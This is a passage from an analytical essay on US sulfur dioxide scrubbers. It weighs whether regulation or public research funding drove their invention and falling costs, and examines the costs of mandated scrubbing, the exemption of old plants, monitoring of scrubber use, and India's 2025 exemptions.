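The fixed standard creates the larger incentive, but it also costs more. The two plants together spend $5 million a year under the standard and $2 million with trading. The invention is worth more under the standard mainly because the standard makes the second plant spend so much. Driesen's argument is a good reason to doubt that trading always produces more invention, but it doesn't show that the additional invention is worth its cost.

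Driesen also objects to the usual contrast between "command-and-control" rules and economic incentives. Most traditional standards set a level of performance and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it. That describes the 1971 standard well, but the 1979 standard less so, since only a scrubber could meet it.

Taylor returned to the question in a 2012 study of two trading programs, the national one for SO₂ and a regional one for nitrogen oxides in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. According to Berkeley Lab, where Taylor then worked, analysts had overestimated permit prices in both. When prices stayed low and companies accumulated a large reserve of unused permits, utilities canceled investments in control equipment, and inventors could expect lower returns from their research. Patenting peaked before the programs began, then fell to levels last seen before national regulation started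 in 1970. It fell for technologies with a wide range of costs and technical characteristics, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven’t stimulated innovation* (2012).

The timing fits Taylor's explanation, but low permit prices were not the only change. Wet scrubbers were already mature, and cheap western coal would have reduced demand for them under any rule that let plants switch fuels. In Taylor's earlier patent series, 1992 was one of the highest years, after Congress had passed the law but before trading began. The prospect of a permit market may have encouraged invention until inventors saw the actual prices.

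Economic theory offers another reason to expect less invention under a cap. Scotchmer's *Cap-and-Trade, Emissions Taxes, and Innovation* compares a cap on carbon emissions with a tax. As a cleaner technology spreads under a cap, the price of permits falls, and so does the amount producers will pay to license the technology. Under a tax, the charge per ton stays where the government set it, so the inventor can profit from selling to everyone. The same reasoning applies to scrubbers, because each effective new one left more permits on the market and made the next one less valuable.

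### Improving what the owner pays for

A scrubber's pumps and fans use electricity that the plant could otherwise sell. In *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, Bellas and Lange (2008) found that this use fell by 35 to 45 percent where states had opened their electricity markets to competition. This is probably because a plant in a competitive market keeps the money from any extra power it sells, while a traditional utility could pass the cost of wasted power on to its customers. The switch to SO₂ trading brought no similar reduction. Owners paid for permits only to cover their SO₂, so trading gave them no new reason to save electricity.

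Fixed standards can also reward better removal if they follow the best equipment on the market. Besides meeting the 1979 standard, a large new plant needed a permit showing that it would use the "best available control technology". At first an applicant could reject a slightly more effective scrubber if it cost significantly more. Popp notes that in 1987 EPA told applicants to start with the most effective technology available and to move to a weaker one only if they could show that the first was technically or economically infeasible. This gave vendors of 95 percent scrubbers a selling point that the 90 percent standard alone did not provide. None of these studies measures how much the change mattered, but Taylor and colleagues say the best scrubbers had reached 95 percent by 1989, two years later.

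A regulator who wants better performance as well as lower costs can therefore put a price on every remaining unit of harm and keep it high enough to influence decisions, or tie the requirement to the best equipment available. A fixed standard that is never updated will mainly become cheaper to meet.

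## Separating the effect of regulation from that of research funding

The claim that regulation, rather than research funding, made scrubbers cheaper goes further than the research behind it. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* compares the two causes only for invention, and concludes that technology-push (research funding) appears less effective than demand-pull (regulation). It credits the spread of scrubbers with making them cheaper to build and run, but does not compare that effect with the effect of research. The claim therefore assumes that whatever led people to file patents also lowered costs.

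### Patents, laws and research money

Taylor tested the effect of laws with a regression on the keyword series of patents from 1974 to 1993. Each law has an indicator, a variable that equals one in the years when inventors should be responding to it and zero otherwise. The regression estimates how many more patents inventors filed in those years than in an ordinary year. For an enacted law, the indicator covers the year it took effect, rounded to the nearest January, and the year after, so the 1977 amendments, signed in August, count for 1978 and 1979. The failed acid rain bill of 1987 counts only for 1988 because Taylor assumed that a bill that never passed would have a shorter effect.

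Taylor and colleagues also ran regressions on the longer class-based series, and on public research spending.

| Patents counted | Explanatory variables | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword series | Enacted measures (1977, 1979, 1990) | 49% |
| Keyword series | Enacted measures and the 1985 clean coal program | 49% |
| Keyword series | Enacted measures and the failed 1987 bill | 64% |
| Keyword series, scrubbers and related equipment only | Enacted measures and the failed 1987 bill | 63% |
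| Keyword series, coal cleaning only | Enacted measures and the failed 1987 bill | 73% |
| Class-based series | Enacted measures since 1955 and the failed 1987 bill | 39% |
| Class-based series | Public research spending | 4% |

Research spending did no better at explaining the keyword series.

Part of the gap between 64 and 4 percent comes from the number of variables, since adding even irrelevant variables to a regression raises the share of variance it explains. Four indicators would explain 21 percent on average in 20 years of random data, so 64 percent is still well above chance. One variable would explain 2 or 3 percent on average in about 40 years of random data, so the 4 percent for research spending is about what an unrelated variable would explain.

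### What the 64 percent consists of

Most of the fit comes from two events. In the regression that explains 64 percent of the variation, an ordinary year has about 52 patents. The 1977 amendments add 23 a year, the failed bill adds 16 and the 1990 law adds 5. The 1979 standard, which made scrubbers necessary at every new coal plant, adds nothing, but its window overlaps with that of the 1977 amendments, so the regression can't separate the two well.

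The result for the failed bill is weaker than it looks. An indicator for a single year always fits that year exactly, whatever caused the patents. The increase from 49 to 64 percent therefore shows only that 1988 was a high year. Congress considered several acid rain bills in the 1980s, and Taylor included only the most serious one, which came just before a peak.

Taylor also knew the history when choosing the windows, and so could have picked ones that fit the data. But Taylor applied the same rule to every enacted measure, even where it hurt the fit. The published results imply that inventors filed about 48 patents in 1991, fewer than in an ordinary year, and 66 in 1992, so a window tailored to the data would have left out 1991.

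Taylor showed the patent trend to twelve experts, eleven of whom agreed to interpret it. Ten of the eleven attributed the 1978 and 1992 peaks to the laws. For 1988, eight mentioned expected legislation, and one pointed to research by the utilities' institute and the engineering firm Radian.

For the class-based series, the two-year windows probably understate the effect of regulation. Using them assumes that inventors lose interest soon after a law passes, but a standard that stays in force creates a lasting market. Inventors filed an average of 96 patents a year from 1971 to 1996, compared with at most four a year until the late 1960s. By a rough calculation, a single indicator equal to 0 before 1971 and 1 from then on would explain about nine-tenths of the variance in annual filings since 1955. That wouldn't prove regulation was the cause, because the federal research program expanded at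 about the same time.

### Why research could matter more than 4 percent suggests

Research can take years to produce a patent, so a regression that compares spending and patents in the same year would miss a delayed effect. Federal spending on SO₂ control peaked in fiscal year 1975, and the highest patent counts came three to four years later, in 1978 and 1979. Taylor's regression attributes the peak in those years to the 1977 amendments. Delayed effects of research could therefore explain some of the peak, which contributes most to the 64 percent.

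The spending figures also leave out money from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which did much of the scrubber research, because that money did not come from taxes. They exclude coal cleaning research as well, for which the records were inconsistent.

The data leave out private research. Taylor found budgets for only four vendors, which together spent about $9 million in 1976, or roughly $20 million in 2003 dollars. Much of that probably went to dust collectors, which these companies also made. Hart and Kallas report that EPA's air pollution program typically spent over $30 million a year in 2003 dollars, and over $100 million in some years. Compared with that, private research was probably large enough to matter. If regulation caused companies to spend more on research, the regression's estimate for laws would include the effect of that spending.

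Some observers in the 1970s doubted that regulation had this effect. Taylor quotes a 1977 National Research Council study which found that EPA's legal mandates gave companies too little reason to do their own research, and that some laws might discourage it. Companies patented heavily in those years, so the mandates evidently did not stop them from inventing, but companies might have invented more under better-designed rules.

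Patent counts also understate the contribution of public research. EPA usually put its results in the public domain, and vendors then patented their improvements on them, so those inventions are recorded as the vendors' own. Even so, the Department of Energy owned more of the patents in the keyword series than any other organization, although government agencies together owned only 5 percent.

The best evidence against research funding as the main cause of invention comes from the early 1980s. The Reagan administration and Congress cut EPA's program almost to nothing, mainly out of hostility to the agency rather than because scrubbers no longer needed work. Public research spending stayed below its pre-1975 level until after 1990, apart from a brief rise in 1980. The class-based patent series stayed roughly level from 1974 to 1993, and the keyword series declined only slowly. If patenting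 had depended closely on current federal research money, it should have fallen much further. However, inventors could still draw on earlier federal work, and the utilities' institute had started its own scrubber research in 1974.

### What the research programs produced

Federal research was small at first. The 1955 act authorized $5 million a year for all air pollution, including grants to states, so the near-absence of scrubber patents in the following decade is weak evidence of what a large program could have done. TVA had already tested scrubbing with an ammonia solution in a pilot plant. In 1957, the Bureau of Mines and the federal health department began looking for materials that could absorb SO₂ without water. In 1967, Congress authorized $125 million for research on pollution from burning fuel, although the Senate had proposed $375 million.

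In the 1970s, researchers could test wet limestone scrubbing at several scales. EPA had a 0.1-megawatt pilot plant in North Carolina, TVA built a 1-megawatt unit in Alabama, and the Shawnee prototypes were 10 megawatts each. Failures at Shawnee cost little and every vendor learned from them, whereas a utility that tried an untested change on a 500-megawatt plant risked a costly shutdown.

EPA-funded researchers worked for about a decade on the process that turns scrubber waste into gypsum. They also raised sulfur dioxide removal above 90 percent by adding organic chemicals to the limestone slurry. Researchers discovered dry scrubbing by accident while studying molten carbonate, which was never widely adopted. EPA also funded systems that recycle the absorbing material, but utilities found them too expensive and complicated.

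Taylor and colleagues themselves call Shawnee "key" to the scrubbers now in use around the world. A vendor's representative told Hart and Kallas that government research was "instrumental" in getting the technology to work at a basic level. Vendors helped shape and carry out EPA's program, so they have some stake in praising it. But they also cite specific results, and scrubbers with forced oxidation are now the preferred wet design.

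Rubin and colleagues come closest to connecting research with cost. They credit many of the savings to "sustained R&D programs and inventive activity", but that phrase also covers company research, so it does not show how much public money contributed. Still, "rather than research funding" is hard to defend as a summary of their findings on cost, especially since Taylor, Rubin and the historian David Hounshell worked on both the patent study and the cost study.

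A later project shows that research does little good without a market. Through its clean coal program, the Department of Energy contributed about $64 million to a $150 million scrubber at the Bailly power plant in Indiana. The scrubber removed 94 percent of the SO₂ and cut capital costs by about half, but by late 1999 the developers had reported no further sales in the United States. They had planned the project when they could expect strict scrubber requirements, but the 1990 law let utilities switch to lower-sulfur coal instead. Hart and Kallas add that typical new scrubbers of the mid-to-late 1990s had roughly similar costs and removal rates, so other vendors seem to have made the same progress without this project.

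### A conference paid for by the regulator

Engineers shared much of what they learned at the SO₂ Control Symposium, a technical conference that began in 1969. EPA paid for it alone from 1973 to 1982, when the utilities' institute began to share the cost. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed agreed that the symposium was essential to developing scrubbers, and one thought the informal conversations were more useful than the papers. A vendor told Hart and Kallas that people came to learn rather than to sell.

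Taylor and colleagues used the conference papers to trace who worked with whom. They counted a tie whenever people from two organizations wrote a paper together, and sorted the organizations into types such as utilities, vendors, universities and government agencies. Before the 1977 amendments and the 1979 standard, only 20 percent of ties joined organizations of different types. Between the 1979 standard and the 1990 law, the number of ties and the share between different types both rose substantially. The researchers conclude that stricter rules led people to collaborate more.

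Stricter rules are a plausible reason for the increase in co-authorship at the conference. In the early 1970s, many utilities feared that research on scrubbers would help EPA justify tougher limits. Once they had lost in court and had to comply, they had a reason to help find the cheapest way to do it. But by then the conference was also several years older, and the utilities' institute had become an active research partner. Co-authorship also measures cooperation rather than savings. If anything, the network suggests that rules made publicly funded research more useful, not that they made it unnecessary.

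### Research money spent to defend a rule

Regulation and research also caused each other. The coal industry lobbied for the 1967 research money because cities and states were restricting high-sulfur coal. New York's city council, for example, had severely limited its use in 1965. The industry hoped better technology would preserve its market.

Spending peaked in 1975 for a similar reason. EPA was trying to protect its standard for new plants from further lawsuits, and would have had much less reason to spend the money if there had been no standard. The standard might not have survived another lawsuit without the research, in which case vendors would have lost a large part of their expected market.

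Federal money also paid for the cost data. From 1967, EPA and its predecessors funded TVA to estimate what various scrubbers would cost, and that work produced the early design studies behind the learning curve.

A regression of patents on laws and research spending cannot separate their effects if the laws and the spending caused each other. If the 1971 standard led EPA to spend more on research, that spending was partly a result of regulation. But the engineering knowledge came from the research, and a government that passed the same standard without funding it might not have had the same success.

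### Vendors and foreign plants

The number of American vendors selling scrubbers to utilities rose from one in 1971 to ten in 1974 and sixteen by the end of the decade. Taylor's account suggests that state rules for existing plants attracted many of them, since 72 percent of the scrubbers that started up from 1973 to 1976 were added to old boilers. Most of the vendors were large companies whose main business was something else, and three later left the market.

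Competition among so many vendors probably lowered prices, but it is unlikely to explain most of the decline in estimated costs in the design studies. In 1976 and 1977, most of the vendors or their parent companies had gross profits below 11 percent of revenue, compared with about 14 percent for large American industrial companies. Eliminating an 11 percent margin would lower a price by 11 percent, while the estimated cost of a standard scrubber fell by about half. The profit figures cover whole companies, so margins on scrubbers may have been higher. Competition could also have lowered costs indirectly, by forcing vendors to find cheaper designs.

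Foreign experience is harder to dismiss. Taylor reproduces a table from EPA's 1973 hearings that compares early scrubbers, including two 156-megawatt units that started up within about a month of each other. The unit at Commonwealth Edison's Will County plant in Illinois had clogged mist eliminators, corrosion, and trouble with its reheaters, fans, and pumps. The unit at a Mitsui plant in Japan had none of these problems. The Japanese scrubber used lime instead of limestone, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that some engineers already knew how to build a reliable scrubber in 1972. By the end of the decade, Chiyoda and Mitsubishi were selling scrubbers to American utilities.

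Japanese and German utilities bought scrubbers because their own governments limited emissions. Their experience therefore supports the view that regulation made scrubbers cheaper, but it also means that American regulation and American research each explain a smaller share of the fall in cost.

### The comparison with nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides are a useful comparison because American rules for them stayed lax for much longer than those for sulfur dioxide. They also come from power plants and contribute to smog and acid rain. The most effective control, selective catalytic reduction, typically removes 80 to 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. The plant injects ammonia into the flue gas and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

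Americans invented the catalytic process in 1957, but Japanese and German companies did most of the development. The American standards of 1971 and 1979 were mild enough that utilities could meet them with cheap changes to the burners. Japan's limits took full effect in 1978, and a Japanese coal plant began using catalytic control in 1980. Germany required it at large plants in the mid-1980s. No American coal plant used it until 1993.

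In *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, Yeh, Rubin and colleagues examined US patents granted to inventors from all three countries. To allow for differences in overall patenting, they divided each country's share of nitrogen oxide patents by its share of all patents. Japan had 16 percent of the nitrogen oxide patents and 13 percent of all patents, a ratio of about 1.2, while the American ratio was about 0.9.

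For patents on treating flue gas, the ratio rose in Japan in the mid-to-late 1970s and in Germany in the mid-to-late 1980s, when each country was adopting strict rules. The American ratio showed no such rise, even though EPA was funding research on nitrogen oxides. This fits the view that inventors respond to rules more than to research money. But EPA's research succeeded mainly in burners and combustion, so American inventors may have been responding to the agency's research priorities as well as to mild American standards. Yeh and colleagues also do not control for Japanese or German research spending, and they say their data can't establish causation.

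American inventors also did not respond much when the United States finally adopted strict rules in the mid-to-late 1990s, probably because utilities could buy mature equipment, much of it licensed from Japanese and German companies. A mandate may therefore lead to little domestic invention if companies abroad have already solved the problem.

The cost record also shows how much one country can gain from another's experience. Yeh and colleagues estimate that capital costs for a new American plant fell 14 percent with each doubling of world capacity, most of which was abroad until the late 1990s. Engineers had expected high-sulfur American coal to damage the catalysts, so their early estimates assumed expensive, conservative designs. Foreign experience and the first American installations showed that cheaper designs would work. Between 1987 and 2000, the American price of catalyst, adjusted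 for inflation, fell from $830 to $220 per cubic foot, while the prices of the metals in it did not fall by a similar amount.

### The argument against funding research and waiting

Taylor and colleagues use the history of scrubbers to criticize what they call "RD&D and wait", a policy in which a government funds research, development and demonstration but requires no reduction in pollution until the technology is mature. American agencies had funded research since 1955, yet hardly any American power plants had scrubbers in 1971.

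They give two reasons why waiting would fail. Without buyers, companies have little reason to turn research into products, and the patents that would have informed other inventors never appear. Nobody gains operating experience either, so engineers don't find out which parts corrode or clog at full scale. The country then waits a long time for cleaner air or relies on countries that regulate sooner, which also gain most of the economic benefits of the new industry.

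American utilities saved money on nitrogen oxide controls by relying on other countries to install the first, expensive catalytic systems and buying their own after prices had fallen. The delay harmed the public, however, because power plants' nitrogen oxide emissions peaked in 1978, stayed roughly level until the mid-1990s and fell sharply only after 1998. Waiting also works only if another country installs the technology first, so it can't be every country's policy.

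The argument is strong against funding research with no prospect of a mandate, but weaker against funding research for a few years and announcing in advance when the government will require results. Scrubber costs rose during the 1970s, when utilities were installing units faster than engineers could learn from them. A few more years of testing at Shawnee's scale might have prevented some expensive mistakes. Taylor and colleagues don't compare these options, but they recommend combining regulation with research and support for sharing technology.

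### Evidence that would separate the causes

Engineers could list the main changes that made scrubbers cheaper, such as simpler absorbers and fewer spare units, and estimate how much each one saved. Historians could then trace each change to a public laboratory, a vendor's own research or a problem that operators solved at a working plant. This would directly measure how much each source lowered costs, although many changes would have more than one source.

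Another test would compare vendors that worked closely with EPA to those that did not. If public research mattered, the vendors that worked with EPA should have improved their designs sooner, though EPA may have chosen better companies. The budget cuts of the early 1980s would also make a good test, because progress on scrubbers did not cause them. Costs fell during the 1980s despite the cuts, which suggests that progress did not depend on continued federal spending. But utilities were then installing designs that federal research had helped develop in the 1970s, and the few available cost estimates can't show whether costs would have fallen faster with more research.

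For some technologies, economists have estimated separate learning rates for installed capacity and research. *Reducing the Cost of CCS through "Learning By Doing"* (Rubin 2014), a talk on carbon capture and storage, lists such estimates for wind, solar, gas and hydroelectric power. In the wind studies, costs fell by 10 to 27 percent with each doubling of research. The talk lists no such estimates for coal plants. Estimating separate rates for scrubbers would require the missing private research budgets and many more cost observations. Even then, the estimates would be open to Nordhaus's objection that unrelated progress can be counted as learning when a curve is fitted.

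### "Rather than" or "together with"

The evidence suggests that regulation did more to spur invention than public research spending did. Patenting rose sharply as national standards approached, stayed high after research budgets fell, and followed strict rules in Japan and Germany. The evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from research spending, because the spending data are incomplete and research may have had a delayed effect.

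The fall in scrubber costs is better explained by regulation and research together. Hart and Kallas conclude that regulation is necessary for technology to spread and research is not, but that well-designed research can make compliance cheaper. Regulation gave utilities a reason to buy scrubbers and learn to run them, while public research gave vendors tested designs and gave the regulator evidence that its standard was achievable. Rubin concludes that lowering the cost of carbon capture will require widespread commercial use "in addition to sustained R&D". The scrubber data can't show how much less costs would have fallen under the same rules without government-funded research.

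## Counting what the mandates cost and where they failed

Falling scrubber prices don't show that requiring scrubbers made sense. If a utility could have cut its SO₂ for half the price by switching coal, making it buy a scrubber was wasteful, even if the scrubber cost 11 percent less than the one before it. The federal rules that made scrubbers necessary also left out old plants, which were the main source of the pollution, and a scrubber removes SO₂ only while the plant is running it.

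### Who wanted every plant to scrub

The best-known criticism of the 1977 amendments is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean coal/dirty air* (1981), whose subtitle describes the Clean Air Act as a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". The book grew out of a 1980 law review article. *The Clean Air Act*, a 1981 Cato Institute summary, sets out the book's account of how Congress came to favor scrubbers.

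Congress had to decide how much SO₂ a new plant could emit and whether every plant had to scrub, whatever coal it burned. Environmental groups preferred a low ceiling with universal scrubbing, but utilities and eastern coal producers opposed that. Environmental groups would not accept a high ceiling with optional scrubbing, and neither would eastern coal producers, because utilities could meet it by buying western coal. That left a low ceiling with optional scrubbing or a high ceiling with universal scrubbing.

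Eastern coal producers wanted the high ceiling with universal scrubbing because a utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had little reason to pay to ship cleaner coal from Wyoming. Environmental groups took the same side, partly because they distrusted methods such as intermittent controls, which were hard to verify, and partly because scrubbers would keep the air clean in the West, where plants already burned low-sulfur coal. The United Mine Workers and the National Clean Air Coalition lobbied together. Popp also says the requirement was meant to protect the jobs of miners in high-sulfur states.

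Ackerman and Hassler argue that the result could be dirtier air at a higher price. A Midwestern plant burning local coal that produces 6.6 pounds of SO₂ per million Btu would emit 0.66 pounds after 90 percent removal. If it burned western coal that produces 0.8 pounds and removed half, it would emit 0.4 pounds. A rule requiring 90 percent removal from all coal would forbid the cleaner option.

### What a ton cost

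In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, Smith and Randle (1981) defended EPA's rule and published figures that can be used to check the criticism. Lowell Smith was an EPA official who had managed one of the agency's studies of the rule, and Russell Randle had worked on his staff. Their scrubbing costs are in 1980 dollars and include an extra 30 percent for fitting scrubbers to existing plants. The last two columns of the table exclude that allowance to approximate the cost at a new plant.

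| Coal and type of scrubber | SO₂ per million Btu, untreated | Cost per ton removed, existing plant | Cost per ton removed, new plant | Tons removed per $1 million, new plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern | 6.6 lb | $333 | $256 | 3,900 |
| Southern Appalachian | 1.66 lb | $1,031 | $793 | 1,260 |
| Western, dry scrubber | 0.8 lb | $1,504 | $1,157 | 860 |
| Western, wet scrubber | 0.8 lb | $2,000 | $1,538 | 650 |

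Scrubbing low-sulfur coal costs more per ton of SO₂ removed because the plant needs most of the same equipment to remove less SO₂. A million dollars spent on scrubbing at a new western plant therefore removed less than a quarter as much SO₂ as it would have in the Midwest.

The table does not include switching to low-sulfur coal. Smith and Randle report that low-sulfur coal typically cost 20 percent more than high-sulfur coal. If high-sulfur coal cost $1.50 per million Btu, a plausible price for the time, the premium would be 30 cents. Switching from the 6.6-pound coal to coal that just met the 1971 limit of 1.2 pounds would avoid 5.4 pounds of SO₂ per million Btu for about $111 a ton, compared with $256 a ton for scrubbing at a new Midwestern plant.

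The scrubber does remove more sulfur dioxide, leaving 0.66 pounds per million Btu instead of 1.2. But removing the extra 0.54 pounds would cost about 46 cents, or $1,700 a ton. A regulator could reasonably decide that cleaner air was worth that much, but the average of $256 a ton doesn't show this higher cost.

Learning would have closed the gap slowly. If the whole cost of scrubbing a ton had fallen by 11 percent with each doubling of capacity, going from $256 to $111 would have taken about seven doublings. But the comparison depends on the price premium for low-sulfur coal. A rush to buy that coal would have raised its price, and adapting boilers would have added to the cost of switching. At a premium of about 46 percent, switching and scrubbing would cost the same per ton.

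### The defense of the rule

Smith and Randle mainly object that the critics attacked a rule that EPA proposed in 1978 but did not adopt. The proposal required 90 percent removal at nearly every new plant. The final rule required less removal at plants with low emissions, which made cheaper dry scrubbers practical. Smith and Randle cite projections that utilities would spend $48 billion on capital between 1983 and 2000 under the final rule, compared with $82 billion under the proposal and $40 billion if the 1971 standard had stayed in force.

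They also cite projections that the final rule would cut national SO₂ emissions in 1995 by 3.4 million tons, or 14 percent, compared with the 1971 standard. Some of that reduction would be in the West, where the critics thought scrubbing was pointless. Emissions in the mountain states were projected to rise from 358,000 tons in 1975 to 1.23 million in 1995 under the old standard, but only to 839,000 under the new rule.

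According to the analysis EPA used, a low ceiling with optional scrubbing would have achieved almost the same result as the final rule for almost the same money. Smith and Randle treat this as a defense of the rule, since the supposedly better policy was no better within the model's margin of error. The finding supports the rule against that one alternative, but it also suggests that letting utilities choose the method would have done little or no environmental harm.

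Ackerman and Hassler had also recommended that old plants clean their coal, but Smith and Randle have the better evidence on this point. Coal cleaning cost $200 to $400 per ton of SO₂ removed in the Midwest and northern Appalachia, about the same as scrubbing, and up to $2,800 in southern Appalachia. In 1981, cleaning plants had less than a fifth of the spare capacity needed to clean all the remaining utility coal east of the Mississippi, so the full benefit might not have arrived until the 1990s.

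Much of the defense of the rule rested on dry scrubbing, a technology with hardly any record at full scale. In 1981 utilities were still building the first three full-scale plants that Smith and Randle cited. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted promoting dry scrubbing as a reasonable aim when it upheld the rule.

### Later estimates of the extra cost

People made the same argument in the 1980s about the House bill to put scrubbers on 50 old plants. In *Acid Rain*, an article in *Resources*, the economist Paul Portney compared the bill with a plan that would achieve the same national reduction but let utilities choose how. He wrote that requiring scrubbers would take $20 billion more in capital by 1995 and cost about $1 billion more a year. Portney relied on a study commissioned by the Alliance for Clean Energy, and he wrote the paper behind the article for the same group. However, congressional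 analysts had put the difference higher, at $1.6 billion a year.

For that money, the bill would have prevented the loss of about 17,900 mining jobs in four states, nearly all of them in Illinois and Ohio. That is roughly $56,000 a year per job. Under the cheaper plan, other regions would have gained more mining and transport jobs than those four states lost, so the bill would have left fewer jobs overall. Portney suggested helping the displaced miners directly, with retraining or payments.

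Hancevic (2015), in *Scrubbing vs. Fuel Switching*, estimated the cost of requiring scrubbers after the permit market had begun. The study followed 736 coal-fired generating units that had no scrubber at the start of 1995, only 51 of which added one by 2005. It inferred the units' costs from the choices their owners made as coal and permit prices changed. It estimated that compulsory scrubbing would have cost $14.8 billion more than the permit program over those eleven years, and a uniform limit of 1.2 pounds $4.7 billion more.

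The $14.8 billion overstates the waste, because compulsory scrubbing would also have removed more SO₂. The figure includes scrubbers at units already burning low-sulfur coal, which made up 39 percent of the sample in 1995. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2015) made a fairer comparison, using a uniform standard that allowed the same total emissions as the permit program, and found that permits saved about $240 million in 2002, in 1995 dollars. Hancevic's figure for a uniform limit averages $715 million a year from 2000 to 2005. The saving from flexibility was probably closer to the lower number, though neither study calculates what compulsory scrubbing would cost for the same emissions.

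### Why old plants stayed open

Congress set stricter limits for new plants because adding equipment to old ones is expensive. Smith and Randle's figures suggest this was a poor trade-off. Fitting a scrubber to an old plant cost about 30 percent more, but an old Midwestern plant could still remove a ton of sulfur dioxide for $333, while a new western plant paid over $1,100. Exempting old plants avoided the extra cost of retrofitting but gave up some of the cheapest reductions in the country.

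Exempting old plants also gave owners a reason to put off replacing them. A new 500 MW plant built in the late 1970s needed a scrubber that cost over $100 million, plus the cost of running it, and a utility could avoid both by keeping its old boiler going. An old plant lost its exemption if the owner modified it in a way that raised emissions. But EPA did not count longer hours or higher output as a modification, according to the Cato Institute page that also summarizes law professor David Currie's article on the Act. An owner could therefore run an exempt plant harder without having to meet the new standard.

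Delaying the replacement of old plants can cancel the benefit of a stricter rule for new ones. Suppose an old plant emits 4.2 pounds of SO₂ per million Btu, the figure for average coal in the early 1970s. Its replacement would emit 1.2 pounds under the 1971 standard, or 0.42 pounds under a stricter rule requiring a scrubber that removes 90 percent. For each million Btu of coal burned, the stricter rule saves 0.78 pounds once the new plant is running, but delay adds 3 pounds while the old plant stays open. Over 40 years, total emissions would be higher under the stricter rule if it delayed the replacement by more than about eight years.

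Models from the time suggest that such effects were possible. *An Acid Test for Congress*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, cites a 1979 study of EPA's options in which a higher removal requirement raised both costs and emissions once the study allowed for slower replacement of old plants, even if the scrubbers worked perfectly. In the projections that Smith and Randle cite, the 1978 proposal would have raised Midwestern emissions in 1995 by 171,000 tons compared with the 1971 standard. The final rule would have lowered them by 186,000 tons, but only if dry scrubbers proved as cheap as EPA expected. With the costs of wet scrubbers, the model showed a slight increase in the Midwest, though emissions would still have fallen in the rest of the East.

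These projections also reflect utilities' choice of coal, so they don't isolate the effect of the exemption. Later writers are more confident. In a book described in NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke argue that loopholes, litigation and lenient enforcement let utilities run old coal plants for decades longer than legislators had expected. They attribute hundreds of thousands of deaths to those plants' emissions, but that total includes deaths from plants that would have stayed open under any rule. Swift concludes that stricter standards for new power plants brought neither cheaper compliance nor better environmental results.

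The exemption also limited the market for scrubbers to new plants, and utilities built far fewer of those than expected. Under the 1979 rule, EPA let utilities try promising technologies under looser requirements on 15,000 MW of new coal capacity. Smith and Randle put this at about 7 percent of the new capacity that utilities would build by 1995, which implies a total of about 214,000 MW, or more than 400 plants of 500 MW. Popp's data, which run to 1997, include only 41 scrubbers covered by the 1979 standard. Even if each served 1,000 MW, they would account for less than a fifth of the expected capacity.

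Popp's sample leaves out some scrubbers, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Slower growth in electricity demand would have reduced construction with or without the exemption. Vendors got far fewer chances to learn than planners had assumed. So a forecast that combined the 11 percent learning rate with the expected construction would have predicted savings that did not occur.

### Getting plants to run what they installed

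The owner of an installed scrubber can still save money by turning it off. Hancevic estimates the operating cost in three regions at $12 to $31 per ton of SO₂. A plant that should remove 90,000 tons a year could save roughly $1.1 million to $2.8 million by leaving its scrubber off.

Smith and Randle argue that utilities are more tempted to cheat when they comply by buying low-sulfur coal than when they install scrubbers. Most of a scrubber's cost is fixed, so a utility that secretly turns it off saves only the smaller running cost. A utility that relies on low-sulfur coal pays a premium on every shipment and can save all of it by secretly buying cheaper coal. In the earlier example, that premium was $111 per ton of SO₂ avoided, several times the cost Hancevic gives for running a scrubber. Coal companies were similarly tempted, and EPA's regional staff said that some occasionally tried to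 pass off high-sulfur coal as low-sulfur.

Their evidence that utilities ran scrubbers conscientiously is thin, since it comes from interviews with one consultant and one Justice Department lawyer. An inspector might also struggle to tell a genuine breakdown from a faked one. Requiring a plant to own a scrubber doesn't ensure that the plant runs it properly, so regulators have to measure what leaves the stack.

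Ackerman and Hassler thought coal was easier to check because an inspector could take samples to a laboratory, though the sulfur content of coal varies even within a seam, and the methods of the time gave averages over a day at the power plant or 90 days at a cleaning plant. A continuous monitor in the stack had to complete a reading every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. But the monitors had mechanical problems, and EPA did not require utilities to pass the readings to the plant's operators, who could have fixed a fault at once.

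The permit program combined strict monitoring with a $2,000-a-ton penalty. The penalty was more than 60 times the highest operating cost in Hancevic, so an owner without spare permits had nothing to gain by switching off a working scrubber. Swift reports 100 percent compliance during the program's first phase.

### India's exemptions

Indian regulators have had trouble getting plants to install scrubbers at all. Das (2026) reports in *Most sulphur dioxide around Delhi comes from coal plants* that the environment ministry exempted 78 percent of the country's coal-fired power plants from the requirement in July 2025. A year later, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group critical of the change, published estimates for plants within 300 kilometers of Delhi. The estimates covered 12 plants with 37 generating units, 25 of which had enough public data to analyze.

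Those 25 units emitted an estimated 154,000 metric tons of SO₂ in 2025. Exempt plants produced 81 percent of this, or about 125,000 tons. Scrubbers that removed 95 percent, the highest rate the article gives, could have prevented up to 119,000 tons of the exempt plants' emissions. The group warns that SO₂ forms fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and that emissions could grow if a strong El Niño raises electricity demand and reduces hydropower.

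One possible argument for exemptions, based on the cost figures from the United States, is that scrubbing is poor value at plants that burn low-sulfur coal. A regulator following that argument would exempt the plants that do the least harm, but the exempt plants around Delhi are the largest emitters and are close to one of the world's biggest cities.

The same estimates show roughly how much of the problem comes from the rule's design and how much from its enforcement. Plants without working scrubbers produced about 90 percent of the SO₂, and exempt plants produced 81 percent, so at least 9 percent came from plants that still had to install scrubbers but were running without them. That share can't exceed 19 percent, which is everything the non-exempt plants emitted. Better enforcement of the current rule would therefore reach less than a fifth of the pollution, and reaching the rest would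 require changing the rule.

Before July 2025 the division would have looked different, because the plants that are now exempt were also required to install scrubbers, and most of their emissions came from units that had none. Weak enforcement had left the requirement unmet, and the exemption then removed it. In the United States, by contrast, utilities mostly complied with the rules for new plants. The excess cost of scrubbing low-sulfur coal and the long lives of old plants came largely from the rules themselves, so stricter enforcement would not have prevented them.

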